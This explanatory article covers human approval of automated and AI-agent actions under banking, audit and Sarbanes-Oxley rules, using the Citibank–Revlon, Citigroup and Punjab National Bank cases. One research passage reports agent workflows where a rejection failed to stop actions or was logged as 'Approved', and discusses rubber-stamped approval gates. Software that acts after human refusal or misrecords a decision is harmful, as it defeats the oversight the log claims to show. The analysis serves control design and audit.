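# What financial and medical rules require of human authorization for automated actions

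## What can a person authorize when a machine does the acting?

Human authorization of automated actions means that a machine must wait for a person's permission or stay within limits a person has set. The practice is older than AI. A bank's payment system holds a large transfer until a second employee releases it, and a drug factory cannot sell a batch of tablets until its quality staff have approved it. In finance and medicine, laws and professional standards determine who may give permission, when they may give it, and what they must know.

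Companies now have employees approve the actions of AI agents, and they keep logs of those approvals. The logs may satisfy the older financial and medical rules, or they may do little more than shift the blame for a mistake onto an employee who clicked "approve" without checking. Which is true depends on what the employee approved and what a valid approval would have required.

### AI agents and approval logs

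An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out actions in other systems, such as paying an invoice or drafting an order. Experts have not settled on a definition, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its advice to companies, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, uses a similar definition in its guidance *GenAI*, where agents complete tasks on a user's behalf and act without predefined rules. Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, says in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that brokerage firms have begun to explore agents that execute trades, among others.

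The model inside an agent only produces output. To make a payment, it outputs the name of a function and the payee, amount, and account number as the function's arguments. Other software, which engineers call the harness, then runs the function. An approval gate stops the harness before it runs the function. In the version from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the agent pauses and the application receives the function name and arguments, which it can show to a user to approve or reject.

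An approval log is a record that a named person approved or rejected an action proposed by an agent, usually with the time and a copy of the proposal. Fruxon's *Approval Auditing*, the documentation of one commercial product, lists what such a record can hold. The product writes one entry when the gate stops the agent and another when somebody responds, or when the request lapses. Put together, the two entries for an invoice might look like this invented example:

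| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | 7716, from the accounts-payable agent |
| Proposed action | Pay invoice 20388: €18,400 to Keller Pumpen, account ending 0417 |
| Time of request | 3 November 2026, 14:02:10 |
| Person responding | J. Brandt, signed in to the dashboard |
| Decision | Approve |
| Comment | None |
| Time of response | 14:02:16 |

Brandt took six seconds, and the entry doesn't show whether Brandt opened the invoice or had ever heard of the supplier. IMDA advises companies to track response times because a short one may indicate automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output without enough checking. It also suggests counting how often people reject or change what an agent proposes, since a very low rate may indicate rubber-stamping.

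### Authorization, review, supervision and accountability

Brandt's click authorized the payment by giving permission in advance for one act. An internal auditor who pulls forty paid invoices in December and compares them with the delivery notes is reviewing the payments, too late to stop any of them. A financial controller who follows the agent's error rate all year and can switch it off is supervising the agent. If the €18,400 went to a fraudster, the company may be accountable to its shareholders and perhaps to a regulator, whatever Brandt clicked, and accountability can fall on people who never saw the invoice.

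Under the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, managers should have different people authorize, record and review transactions, so that no one person controls a whole transaction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents. It defines *authorisation* as an agent acting with a mandate from a principal, the person or organization it acts for, and *oversight* as the ability of the people responsible to see what the agent does, understand it and intervene. Oversight in this sense is close to what a financial regulator would call supervision, and it fails once the agent works faster than the supervisor can read. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also distinguishes oversight, which can stop an action, from governance, which makes an organization answer for it.

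Authorization and review are the pair most easily confused. A manager can authorize an action without reviewing it, and the approval log will look the same either way. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of control while actual control weakens. The article supports this point with argument and does not measure how common such arrangements are.

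### The four things a person may approve

Rules ask people to approve a single action, a system before anyone uses it, a record, or a set of controls over a period.

A manager who releases one supplier payment is authorizing an action. The manager can check the payment's details first, and the permission ends when the payment goes out.

A trading firm's risk officer approves a new order-placing program, with a cap on order size, before it sends any orders to the market. This is authorization of a system. The machine may then act thousands of times without further permission, so the limits take the place of individual approvals. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, that operates under this kind of authorization. Before each monthly cycle, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, the caps on expense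 claims and the maximum total bank transfer. Hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that fall outside it. Authorization of a system can also become outdated when the system changes. GAO therefore wants each change to an information system to be authorized, tested and independently reviewed, and a new version of an agent's model seems to be such a change.

A supervisor at a drug plant who reads and signs the batch record of a finished lot of tablets is giving record approval. The machines have already mixed and pressed the tablets, and the supervisor is accepting the written account of how they did it. The signature may still control what happens next, such as whether the lot goes on sale.

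A chief financial officer certifies, in a signed yearly statement, that the company's controls over its financial reporting work. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) explains that reliable accounts depend in part on how well those controls are designed and how well they operate. The officer vouches for the controls as a whole and may not have seen a single invoice. The statement allows for some failures, since under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard US auditors follow when they examine such controls, a control can count as effective even if it has not worked every time.

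A click does not always make clear which of these a person has approved. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, asks engineers for approval before it edits files, and that approval lasts for the session. It also asks before it runs a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, but that approval can be permanent for the project or the command. An engineer who had only one command in mind has then authorized a small system. As a partial safeguard, the software can ask again when a later command fits an approved pattern but looks suspicious.

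There are good reasons to have people approve systems or batches rather than single acts. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adds that asking for approval act by act may invite automation bias, and would rather have one person approve a well-defined batch. These are arguments about good design, but where a rule requires a person to approve each act, a standing permission does not meet it, even with sensible limits.

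### What makes an approval valid

An approval may need up to nine properties. Few rules require all nine, and which ones they require depends on what the person is approving.

- *Identity*: a reader of the record can tell which person approved, and the system verified that it was that person.
- *Authority*: the person's role covers this kind of act and this amount.
- *Competence*: the person knows the subject well enough to spot a bad proposal.
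- *Independence from the preparer*: the approver is someone other than the person who prepared the thing.
- *Sufficient information*: the approver had the facts that matter to the decision before making it.
- *Intention to approve*: the person meant the click or signature as approval of this thing.
- *Timing*: the approval came before the act took effect.
- *Link to the exact thing approved*: what went ahead was the same payment, order or version that the person approved.
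- *Power to refuse*: a "no" would have stopped the act, and the approver was free to give it.

Authority and competence are old requirements. An auditor who tests a control under the PCAOB's standard should find out whether the person performing it has both. According to GAO, the principal way to keep out invalid transactions is to have them authorized by people acting within the scope of their authority. Auditors also classify controls by timing. A preventive control works before an unwanted event and a detective control finds it afterwards, and GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first. The signature on a batch record comes after manufacturing but must come before the sale.

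Agent software can weaken the independence of an approval without anyone noticing. AWS recommends its simple yes-or-no gate when the person using the application is also the approver, and a different design when a separate reviewer decides. With the simple gate, an employee can tell an agent to pay an invoice and then approve the agent's proposal. The log will name an agent and an approver, even though only one human was involved. That may not satisfy maker-checker, a control that requires one person to prepare a transaction and a different person to approve it.

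Sufficient information is harder to define, because it depends on what the approver needed to know. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) criticizes the bare prompt "allow this action?" because it doesn't show people what authority they are lending. Bernstein's *Approval cards v2*, a feature of another agent tool, shows the approver the action, the agent's stated reason, an estimate of the damage the action could do and a way to undo it. The software computes a hash of the whole card, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the content, so an investigator can later prove what the approver was shown. This improves on Brandt's log entry, but it doesn't prove that the approver read the card, and the stated reason comes from the agent whose proposal is in question. Adding more detail may not help. IMDA warns that people struggle with long logs and raw data,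 and it recommends short requests that make the risk clear.

Zhao examines how an approval is tied to the exact thing approved, using a constructed case of an agent that emails documents for a firm. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment before an email goes out. For one email, a server outside the agent's control logged that approval three seconds before the agent wrote its own log entry. For another, the only trace was a confirmation in the agent's chat window, recorded in the agent's own log. Zhao treats the second email as a breach of the policy, provided the server's log is complete. An auditor can't determine from either record what the employee understood or intended, so a log can support the claim that the employee meant to approve an email but can't prove it.

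*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recorded decisions controlled what software did. The researchers took public workflows from n8n, a tool for chaining applications together, and replayed the steps after the approval gate with identical content, once with Approve and once with Reject. They could compare the two outcomes in 59 workflows. Reject stopped the action in 55 and failed to stop it in four. Three of those four sent a customer reply, queued a video or published a social media post without checking the decision; the fourth followed its rejection path and then wrote the status "Approved". An inspector who only checked that each workflow had an approval gate would have passed all four. The test shows that a log can contain a refusal that had no effect, but it is weak evidence of how often a bank's software would fail in this way, because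 the workflows were public ones chosen for their readable approval paths.

In a simulated bank, the same researchers had a user approve one transfer, then withdraw that approval and approve a different transfer. The first transfer still went out in all four of these runs with each of three models. The cause was how the surrounding software handled the pending approval. In a separate test of 300 refusals, none of the three models carried out an action the user had denied.

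Reviewers need time and "organizational protection" to judge independently, according to *The safety failures we are not instrumenting*. An employee who expects to get in trouble for holding up payments has little freedom to reject one, even if the system provides a Reject button.

### Who writes the rules, and how far they bind

Seven bodies matter most for listed companies, trading firms, drug makers and hospitals:

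- The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, is the US federal agency for securities markets and for what listed companies disclose.
- FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms under SEC oversight.
- The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, is a nonprofit corporation that Congress created to oversee the auditors of listed companies. It updated its agenda for new standards in October 2026, as reported by Hagy (2026), in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*.
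- ESMA, the European Securities and Markets Authority, drafts detailed rules and issues guidance for EU markets, while national authorities supervise most trading firms.
- The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, including how factories make them.
- The DEA, or Drug Enforcement Administration, controls the prescribing and handling of opioids and other restricted drugs in the United States.
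- CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, runs the US public health insurance programs and sets conditions that hospitals must meet to take part in them.

Their documents differ in legal force. A statute, which a legislature passes, ranks highest. A regulation ranks below it. An agency writes a regulation under a power that a statute gives it, and the regulation binds like law as long as it stays within that power. The EU's AI Act is formally a "regulation", but the European Parliament and Council enacted it and it ranks with statutes. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, is largely a directive, which member states have to write into their own law. A law can be in force before all its duties apply. Zhao notes that the AI Act's articles on logging and human oversight of high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 for some uses and from August 2028 for others.

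The PCAOB adopts auditing standards with the SEC's approval. These standards bind auditors, but they affect companies indirectly, because an auditor who has to test a control will ask the company for evidence that it works.

Guidance explains how an agency reads its rules or what it considers good practice, but creates no duties of its own. Ruppert says so in a disclaimer, and also reminds firms there that FINRA's existing rules still apply when they use AI, so a firm cannot treat the lack of a rule about agents as permission. The same text can bind some organizations and not others. By statute, US executive agencies must follow GAO's control standards, for example, while a city government or a charity can choose whether to adopt them.

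A firm's own policy ranks lowest. It binds employees through their contracts, but a regulator ordinarily cannot punish a firm just for ignoring it unless a rule requires the firm to have proper procedures. For example, FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each brokerage firm to keep a reasonably designed system of supervision, so a firm that writes an approval policy and then ignores it may be breaking that rule.

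## What does maker-checker require of the second person, and how has it failed?

In maker-checker, one bank employee (the maker) prepares a transaction and another (the checker) approves it. Of all banking controls, it most resembles an AI agent's approval gate. Banks use it against both mistakes and theft. The checker needs attention and the right information to catch a mistake, and independence from the maker to stop a theft.

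### A payment from entry to reconciliation

Suppose a machine-tool company asks its bank to wire $240,000 to a supplier. The steps that follow are typical of a payment that bank staff enter by hand.

1. *Entry.* A clerk copies the payee, account number, amount and date from the company's signed request into the payment system. The clerk's login can create a payment but can't send one.
2. *Lock.* When the clerk submits the payment, the system freezes it. Anyone who wants to change a digit has to send it back to the clerk, and the corrected payment needs a new check.
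3. *Check.* A second employee opens the signed request and compares it with the entry field by field. The employee may also call the company, on a number the bank already has, to confirm that the request is genuine. Some systems make the checker type the amount and account number again without seeing the first entry.
4. *Release.* The checker releases the payment or, if the amount is large, passes it to a third employee with a higher limit. The system refuses a release from the login that made the entry.
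5. *Reconciliation.* Afterwards, an employee who had no part in the payment compares the messages the bank sent with its own ledger and with statements from other banks.

The checker needs the signed request to tell whether the clerk's summary is wrong. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits and supervises many banks, lists controls over source documents among its points for examiners of wire transfers. The list also covers callbacks, a log of wires, dollar limits, and separate staff for originating, testing and approving payments.

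### Where the duty comes from

US bank examiners look for a second person, but the manuals they work from are guidance. The main one is *Wholesale Payment Systems* (2004) from the FFIEC, the council through which US bank regulators agree on common ways of examining banks. The steps in its *Tier II Examination Objectives and Procedures* include checking whether a bank has "dual control" over funds transfers. The FFIEC's *FedLine Booklet* (2003), which covers a program banks used to reach the Federal Reserve's payment services, calls for access controls so that "only authorized staff can create, verify, and send funds transfer instructions". The FDIC (2024) still listed the wholesale payments booklet as a reference for its examiners.

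The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says in its 2001 booklet *Internal Control* that typical controls "separate and rotate duties", among other things. The binding standards behind such manuals, which the US agencies set under a 1991 statute, require internal controls suited to a bank's size and risks but don't mention a second approver. An examiner who finds one employee both entering and releasing large wires can still conclude that the bank's controls are inadequate, and the regulator can order the bank to fix them.

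The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) comes closer to defining maker-checker. Its technology risk guidelines include a principle called "never alone", under which staff carry out certain sensitive functions together, or a function is "performed by one person and checked by another". The guidelines use the term maker-checker only for corporate customers who authorize their own transactions, and there MAS asks the bank to assess whether the control suits the risk. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the guidelines explain a separate, mandatory MAS notice. Sovereign Group's *MAS enhances Guidelines to combat heightened cyber risks* explains that the guidelines don't bind banks by themselves, but MAS expects banks to observe them and considers whether they do when it assesses their risk. In 2019, after inspecting banks' payment operations, MAS also issued guidance on access to SWIFT,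 the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Rahmat Lim's *MAS issues guidance to enhance banks’ operational controls* lists segregation of duties and better management of SWIFT access rights among the improvements MAS wanted.

The Reserve Bank of India's *Master Direction on Information Technology Governance, Risk, Controls and Assurance Practices* (2023) is binding, was issued under powers in Indian banking law, and took effect in April 2024. Banks must manage their IT operations "while ensuring effective segregation of duties" and keep audit trails detailed enough to serve as forensic evidence. The segregation clause is about running IT systems, so it is a weaker basis for requiring a second check on each payment than its binding force might suggest.

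In the EU, the Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to have "adequate internal control mechanisms" and leaves most of the detail to guidelines and national rules. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, provides some of it in a circular known as MaRisk, which sets out BaFin's interpretation of a binding section of the German Banking Act. Under the circular, banks should give incompatible tasks to different employees and keep trading separate from settlement all the way up to the management board. A loan that the bank considers significant for its risk needs two votes in favor, one from the sales side and one from a separate back office.

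### Can software be the maker or the checker?

The regulators wrote these texts about human makers and checkers. The FFIEC refers to "authorized staff", the FDIC to "funds transfer personnel", and MAS to one person checking another. None of them expressly bans software from either role, but a bank that replaced its checker with a program would have trouble reconciling this with their wording. Software already screens payments against sanctions lists and amount limits, in addition to the human check.

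It is easier to let software be the maker. Banks already accept payment files from their customers' accounting systems. The Reserve Bank of India forbids manual intervention in data while it moves between critical applications, so that nobody can alter it on the way. An agent that retypes figures from an invoice into a payment system fits that rule awkwardly, because no person handles the data but the agent can introduce an error just as a clerk could.

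If the same employee instructs the agent and approves its entry, the safer reading of MAS's wording is that this employee is the maker and someone else must be the checker.

Supervisors have mostly addressed agents in more general terms. In November 2025, for example, MAS proposed guidelines on AI risk management that cover AI agents. A bank that uses an agent in payment approval must therefore rely largely on rules designed for clerks, and those rules have failed with clerks in several ways.

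### Citibank and Revlon: three people with the same wrong belief

Citibank administered loans to the cosmetics company Revlon on behalf of its lenders. In August 2020 it had to pass on $7.8 million in interest to them as part of a deal to restructure $1.8 billion of Revlon's debt. According to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, could process the deal only if staff entered it as a full repayment of the loans. Staff then had to direct the principal (the amount borrowed) to an internal "wash account" so that only the interest would leave the bank.

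Citibank required three people to approve such a payment, a procedure it called "six-eye" review. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan described their actions in a February 2021 ruling. The "principal", "front" and "fund" fields in Flexcube controlled where the principal went, and Citibank's manual required staff to enter the wash account in all three.

- Arokia Raj, a contractor in India, was the maker. Raj put the wash account in the "principal" field only and believed that this would keep the principal inside the bank.
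- Santhosh Ravi, another contractor in India, was the checker. Ravi reviewed the entry with the same belief and found nothing wrong.
- Vincent Fratta, a Citibank manager in Delaware, gave the final approval. Fratta also thought one field was enough, and replied that the principal was going to the wash account.

Before the payment went out, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, and Ravi had to choose whether to continue. The warning gave no amount, and it would have appeared for a correct payment too, because the interest had to leave the bank. Ravi continued, and Citibank sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money on top of the interest. Its staff discovered the error the next day while reviewing the previous day's payments.

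All three people did their step, and the control still failed because they shared a misunderstanding of the software. Banks count approvers, but an extra approver adds little protection if all of them are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss one error in ten. If their misses are independent, both will miss one error in a hundred. If they miss errors for the same reason, both will miss one in ten, and a third reviewer with the same misunderstanding won't catch any more.

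The reviewers didn't check the entry against the manual, which could have corrected them. A screen showing the total about to leave the bank would probably have worked better, because anyone expecting $7.8 million would notice $900 million, even without understanding the three fields. Approval gates for AI agents can have the same weakness. When a gate shows only a function's name and arguments, the approver, like Fratta, sees what has been filled in and has to work out the effect.

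Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it, but a federal appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022 because the loan was not yet due and the lenders had reason to suspect a mistake. The appeal did not concern the findings about the three approvers.

### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit: a mistake in plain sight

In April 2024 a payments employee at Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, meant to credit $280 to a customer's account but credited $81 trillion. A second official, assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next morning, also missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit went through, and Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later (Fortune 2025, citing the Financial Times). The Financial Times traced the mistake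 to a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field was prefilled with fifteen zeros that the employee had to delete.

The amount was about 290 billion times too large. A checker could see that without understanding loan software, so inattention is a more likely explanation here than a shared false belief. The OCC had warned in its 2001 booklet that even well-trained staff can become "distracted, careless, tired, or confused". A badly laid-out screen could also account for part of the failure, but Citigroup has not made public what the checker's screen showed or how many other transactions the checker had to review that day. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) quotes Anna Kooi of the accounting firm Wipfli, who suggested gaps in training, poorly set alerts or "cultural complacency" as possible causes.

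Citigroup told Lake that it could not have executed a payment of this size, and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving the bank. Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025) also reported that no funds left. The bank's defense is plausible, since the entry was between two of its own ledger accounts, but it means the bank was relying on automatic limits and later detection to make up for a failed human check. Those limits would help less with a smaller error. If the employee had credited $28,000 instead of $280, the amount might have passed every automatic control, leaving the error to be caught by the same two people who had missed the $81 trillion one.

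According to an internal report that Lake describes, Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and thirteen the year before. A near miss here is a payment of the wrong amount that the bank manages to recover. These figures don't give a failure rate for checkers because they leave out the errors that checkers caught.

The OCC fined Citibank $400 million in 2020, citing long-standing weaknesses in its risk management and internal controls. Lake attributes the fine to the Revlon payment, but given the OCC's stated reasons, it is poor evidence of what regulators thought of that one approval.

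### Punjab National Bank: when the second person is part of the scheme

At Punjab National Bank (PNB), a large state-controlled Indian bank, the separation of roles itself broke down. The fraud involved letters of undertaking, guarantees that let an Indian importer borrow from a foreign bank. If the importer doesn't repay the loan, the bank that issued the letter must. Prosecutors allege that staff at one Mumbai branch issued 1,214 fraudulent letters, worth about $3.73 billion, between 2011 and 2017 for companies of the jeweler Nirav Modi. In *Order Below Exhibit No. 517*, Judge Gujarathi (2025) summarizes the case against two branch officials, deputy manager Gokulnath Shetty and a junior colleague, Manoj Kharat.

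Witness statements describe both the bank's procedure and what investigators found. The London judge who considered India's request to extradite Modi, Goozée (2022), in *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi*, sets out the statements behind this comparison:

| Step | Procedure | What the witnesses reported |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The importer submits a request with invoices and shipping documents | A Modi employee delivered the papers and collected the originals again some days later |
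| Approval | The branch head approves the letter if the importer has enough credit, or puts up 110% of the amount in cash | The companies had neither a credit limit for these letters nor cash behind them |
| Message | Foreign exchange staff send a SWIFT message to the foreign bank | The messages went out, and foreign banks lent money on them |
| Recording | Staff enter the letter in the core banking system and charge a commission | Staff never entered 1,208 letters, and the bank collected about 3% of the commission due on the last 150 |

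The foreign banks had no reason to doubt the messages, which came through the proper network. PNB's ledger showed no debt because the SWIFT system was not connected to the core banking system, and staff sent the messages without recording the debt. The money borrowed under the eight letters that started the investigation went to pay off earlier loans, which helps explain how such a scheme could continue for years without a default.

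How the officials got past the controls inside SWIFT is less certain. Oman Observer's *Officials illegally accessed Level-5 SWIFT password, shared with firm* (2018) reported that Shetty told investigators he had obtained a high-level SWIFT password without permission and shared it with employees and directors of Modi's company. This was a press account of questioning after an arrest, not a court finding. If it is true, the system could have recorded an approval from a valid login without showing who gave it. Collusion is harder to detect than a shared password because two real employees each use their own login and every log entry is accurate.

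India's central bank had warned banks of the danger in August 2016, after a similar fraud at another state-owned bank. It advised them to consider connecting SWIFT to their core systems and to define which large transactions needed "third-level authorization". A central bank official later testified that PNB should also have been comparing its SWIFT messages with its core system every day. PNB's managers discussed the central bank's advice, but the IT department put off connecting the systems until a planned software upgrade, and the chief executive approved the delay.

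A third approver might have made the fraud harder, since the officials would have needed another accomplice or another password. The daily comparison looks like the stronger measure, because somebody outside the branch could have matched each message with a ledger entry without trusting anyone who had approved it. The first unrecorded letter would have stood out. The branch's auditors reported nothing adverse during the period, and the scheme came to light only after Shetty retired in May 2017. When Modi's companies asked for new letters the following January, other staff insisted on a full cash deposit, and then found that eight earlier letters, which were about to fall due, were not recorded in the core system.

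The criminal cases are not over. Goozée had to decide only whether Modi had a case to answer. *Nirav Modi application to reopen extradition appeal refused* (3 Raymond Buildings, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a London court refused to reopen Modi's appeal against extradition. In India, Gujarathi dismissed the charges against one former executive director, K.V. Brahmaji Rao. The judge accepted that the central bank's directions bind banks and their officers, but found no evidence that Rao had acted dishonestly.

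Gujarathi's order also describes PNB's reply to a questionnaire the central bank sent in October 2016. A general manager answered that no financial SWIFT message could go out without an entry in the core system, and that branches were reconciling the two. Both statements were false. Roy reported in *Top executives at fraud-hit PNB misled RBI, CBI alleges* that prosecutors later accused senior executives of misleading the central bank. Anyone with access to both systems could have disproved the reply by comparing a few weeks of the branch's SWIFT messages with its ledger.

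## What does Sarbanes-Oxley require of a manager's approval?

In answering a one-off questionnaire, the Punjab National Bank manager vouched for a control that didn't work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the top officers of companies listed in the United States to make such statements regularly, and they can go to prison for some false ones. The Act doesn't specify who must approve a payment, but any approval that a company counts among its controls has to stand up to testing.

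### What the officers sign

| Section | Who | How often | What they state | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | With every annual and quarterly report | The report is accurate to their knowledge, and they have evaluated the controls | None in the section; the SEC can sue under securities law |
| 404(a) | Management | Yearly | Whether controls over financial reporting were effective at year-end | As for 302 |
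| 404(b) | Outside auditor, at larger companies | Yearly | The auditor's own opinion on those controls | As for 302 |
| 906 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | With every periodic report that contains financial statements | The report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison for a knowing violation, $5 million and 20 years for a willful one |

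Section 302, as set out in the U.S. Code (2010), also requires the officers to certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, that they evaluated them within the 90 days before the report, and that they told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses. They must also have disclosed any fraud, however small, involving managers or other employees with a significant role in the controls.

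The yearly assessment under section 404 (*15 USC 7262*, U.S. Code, 2020) covers only controls over financial reporting. Smaller companies don't need an auditor's opinion on it, and neither do "emerging growth companies", a category for recently listed firms. In 2020 the SEC extended the exemption to certain companies with low revenue. Their managers still have to make the assessment, according to *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (Federal Register, 2020).

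Section 906, as worded in the U.S. Code, threatens officers with prison only if they certify a report knowing that it falls short. An officer who signs carelessly but honestly believes the report is right does not commit the crime. In civil enforcement, a review of five years of SEC cases found that the agency was "disinclined to pursue violations" of section 302 unless there was also fraud or a significant accounting irregularity (*SOX 302 Certifications*, 2020). If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, section 304 requires the certifying officers to repay bonuses and stock profits from the twelve months after the faulty report came out.

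### No duty to approve each transaction

Sarbanes-Oxley does not require a person to approve each transaction. It requires controls that work and evidence that they do.

Listed companies had to keep internal accounting controls long before Sarbanes-Oxley. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, traces the duty to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. That law calls for reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's general or specific authorization. A general authorization covers a class of transactions, so management can use one to authorize an automated system. The PCAOB's AS 2201 similarly includes in internal control reasonable assurance that the company receives and spends money only as management and directors authorize.

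A company could therefore let an AI agent pay every invoice under €20,000 that matches a purchase order and a delivery note, without a person approving each payment. The company would comply if the agent stayed within those limits and the company could prove it. A company whose employee approves every payment without checking it could still fail to comply.

### How an auditor tests an approval

An auditor working under AS 2201 starts with the financial statements and looks for places where a material misstatement could arise, meaning one large enough to matter to investors. The auditor needs to test only the controls that address such a risk. J. Brandt's €18,400 payment to Keller Pumpen, from the invented log entry earlier, would be too small to matter at most listed companies, but the approval gate for all the company's supplier payments might well matter.

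If the company relies on that gate to keep wrong invoices out of its accounts, the auditor will often begin with a walkthrough, following one invoice from its arrival to the ledger with the same documents and software the staff use. During it, the auditor asks employees what they think the procedure requires of them. Asking Citibank's approvers in 2020 which fields kept the Revlon loan's principal inside the bank could have exposed their misunderstanding.

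The auditor then tests whether the control's design would prevent or detect a material error if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it exactly as prescribed. Brandt's screen showed a payee, an amount and an account number. If the procedure doesn't tell Brandt to open the invoice and the delivery note, the design is deficient, because Brandt can't spot a bill for pumps that never arrived, even by checking the screen carefully.

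If the design is sound, the auditor tests whether the control operates as designed. A response after six seconds would suggest that Brandt had skipped the comparison. Under AS 2201, a control is also deficient in operation if the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or competence, even if they carry out every step. For example, an approver with a €10,000 limit has no authority to approve an €18,400 payment.

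The PCAOB ranks the auditor's methods by the strength of the evidence they usually give. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and repeating the control. Asking alone is never enough. An approval log is a document, so it's better evidence than Brandt's word. To repeat Brandt's check, the auditor would take the invoice, purchase order and delivery note for each payment in a sample and decide whether the payment deserved approval.

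Even that test can be hard to interpret when an agent is usually right. If every payment in the sample was correct, the auditor would have approved them all, and so would an employee who clicked "approve" without looking. Similarly, under AS 2201, an auditor can't infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts. The auditor would learn more from payments the approver rejected, with the reasons, and from the recorded results of any deliberately wrong proposals the company had planted.

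When a control fails a test, the auditor looks for other controls that would catch the same errors, such as a month-end reconciliation precise enough to reveal a material amount. If no other control makes up for the deficiency and there is a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement, the company has a material weakness, and the auditor must issue an adverse opinion on its controls. A company can receive an adverse opinion even if its accounts are accurate, because it had no reliable way of knowing that they were.

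### Management review controls

Managers at listed companies also approve totals and estimates. In a management review control, a manager examines figures or reports and follows up on anything that looks wrong. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) lists comparisons of budgets with actual spending as a common example, along with reviews of estimates such as an asset's fair value. The paper found some form of this control in essentially every company's system.

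In a hypothetical company, an AI agent pays freight bills. The controller expects October's freight cost to be €410,000, based on 8,200 shipments at an average of €50. Any difference above €20,000 needs an explanation. The ledger shows €468,000, so the controller pulls the invoices and finds that the agent paid one carrier twice, an overpayment of €55,000. The company recovers the money, and the controller records what happened. The remaining €3,000 difference is below the threshold.

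This review works because the controller based the expected freight cost on something other than the agent's output. If the controller had asked the agent what freight should have cost, the same error could have appeared in both figures. Comparing October with September would also be weaker, because the agent might have paid twice in both months.

The threshold determines what the review can catch. With fifty cost lines and a €20,000 threshold on each, up to €1 million a month could pass uninvestigated. The Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle*, an alert to audit firms, lists the criteria for investigation among the factors that affect a review's precision, along with how predictable the expected figures are and how far the data are broken down. A controller who looks only at the company's total spending may miss a freight overpayment offset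 by a missing electricity bill.

The follow-up matters as much as the comparison. If a controller notices the extra €58,000, asks the accounts department about it and accepts "busy month" as an answer, the error still goes through. An auditor would want to see how the controller investigated the difference and why they considered it resolved.

Finally, a manager's review is only as reliable as the report it uses. If the freight report leaves out invoices that are still waiting in the agent's queue, the total can match the expected amount even though the accounts are incomplete. The Center for Audit Quality therefore tells auditors to test the controls over a system-generated report as well as the review that uses it. For a company with AI agents, this can mean testing the agents' work even though a manager reviews the results.

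### What a sign-off proves

According to the 2013 alert, verifying that someone signed off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective. The auditor needs evidence of what the reviewer did to find and investigate differences, and of what the reviewer concluded.

Neither this Center for Audit Quality alert nor the October 2013 PCAOB staff practice alert it summarizes is binding. FEI Daily, a publication for finance executives, explains that such staff alerts don't establish rules of the Board or go through the full process for new standards. But the point about signatures follows closely from AS 2201, which does bind auditors. Auditors have to determine whether a control is operating as designed, and a signature can't show that if the design calls for a comparison and an investigation.

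The alert makes the point about management reviews, where a manager looks at summarized figures, but it seems to apply at least as well to the approval of a single payment. The entry for Brandt's approval records a name, a decision and two times, so it would only be a sign-off even if it were tamper-proof.

Auditors had begun to expect more by the following year. Academics and senior practitioners discussed the problem at a symposium in Atlanta, summarized in the Center for Audit Quality's *Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* (2014). According to the summary, it was "no longer good enough" for a company to show that a certain person had reviewed and signed a document. Auditors wanted to know what the reviewer had compared the document with. They also had to verify that electronic signatures were authentic as well as present. The summary reports the attendees' opinions,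 which the Center doesn't necessarily share.

Companies have complained about the burden of documentation. Fogarty and colleagues conducted 32 interviews with accounting staff at eight listed companies and, separately, with the companies' auditors. Most supported Sarbanes-Oxley in general, but the company staff felt that auditors wanted a record of every detail and every thought behind a review. More detail led to more questions, which required more documentation. Staff blamed the PCAOB's inspections of audit firms for much of this. The sample is small, and the study had funding from the Center for Audit Quality and a research foundation linked to finance executives, so it is better evidence of how company staff feel than of whether the demands are excessive.

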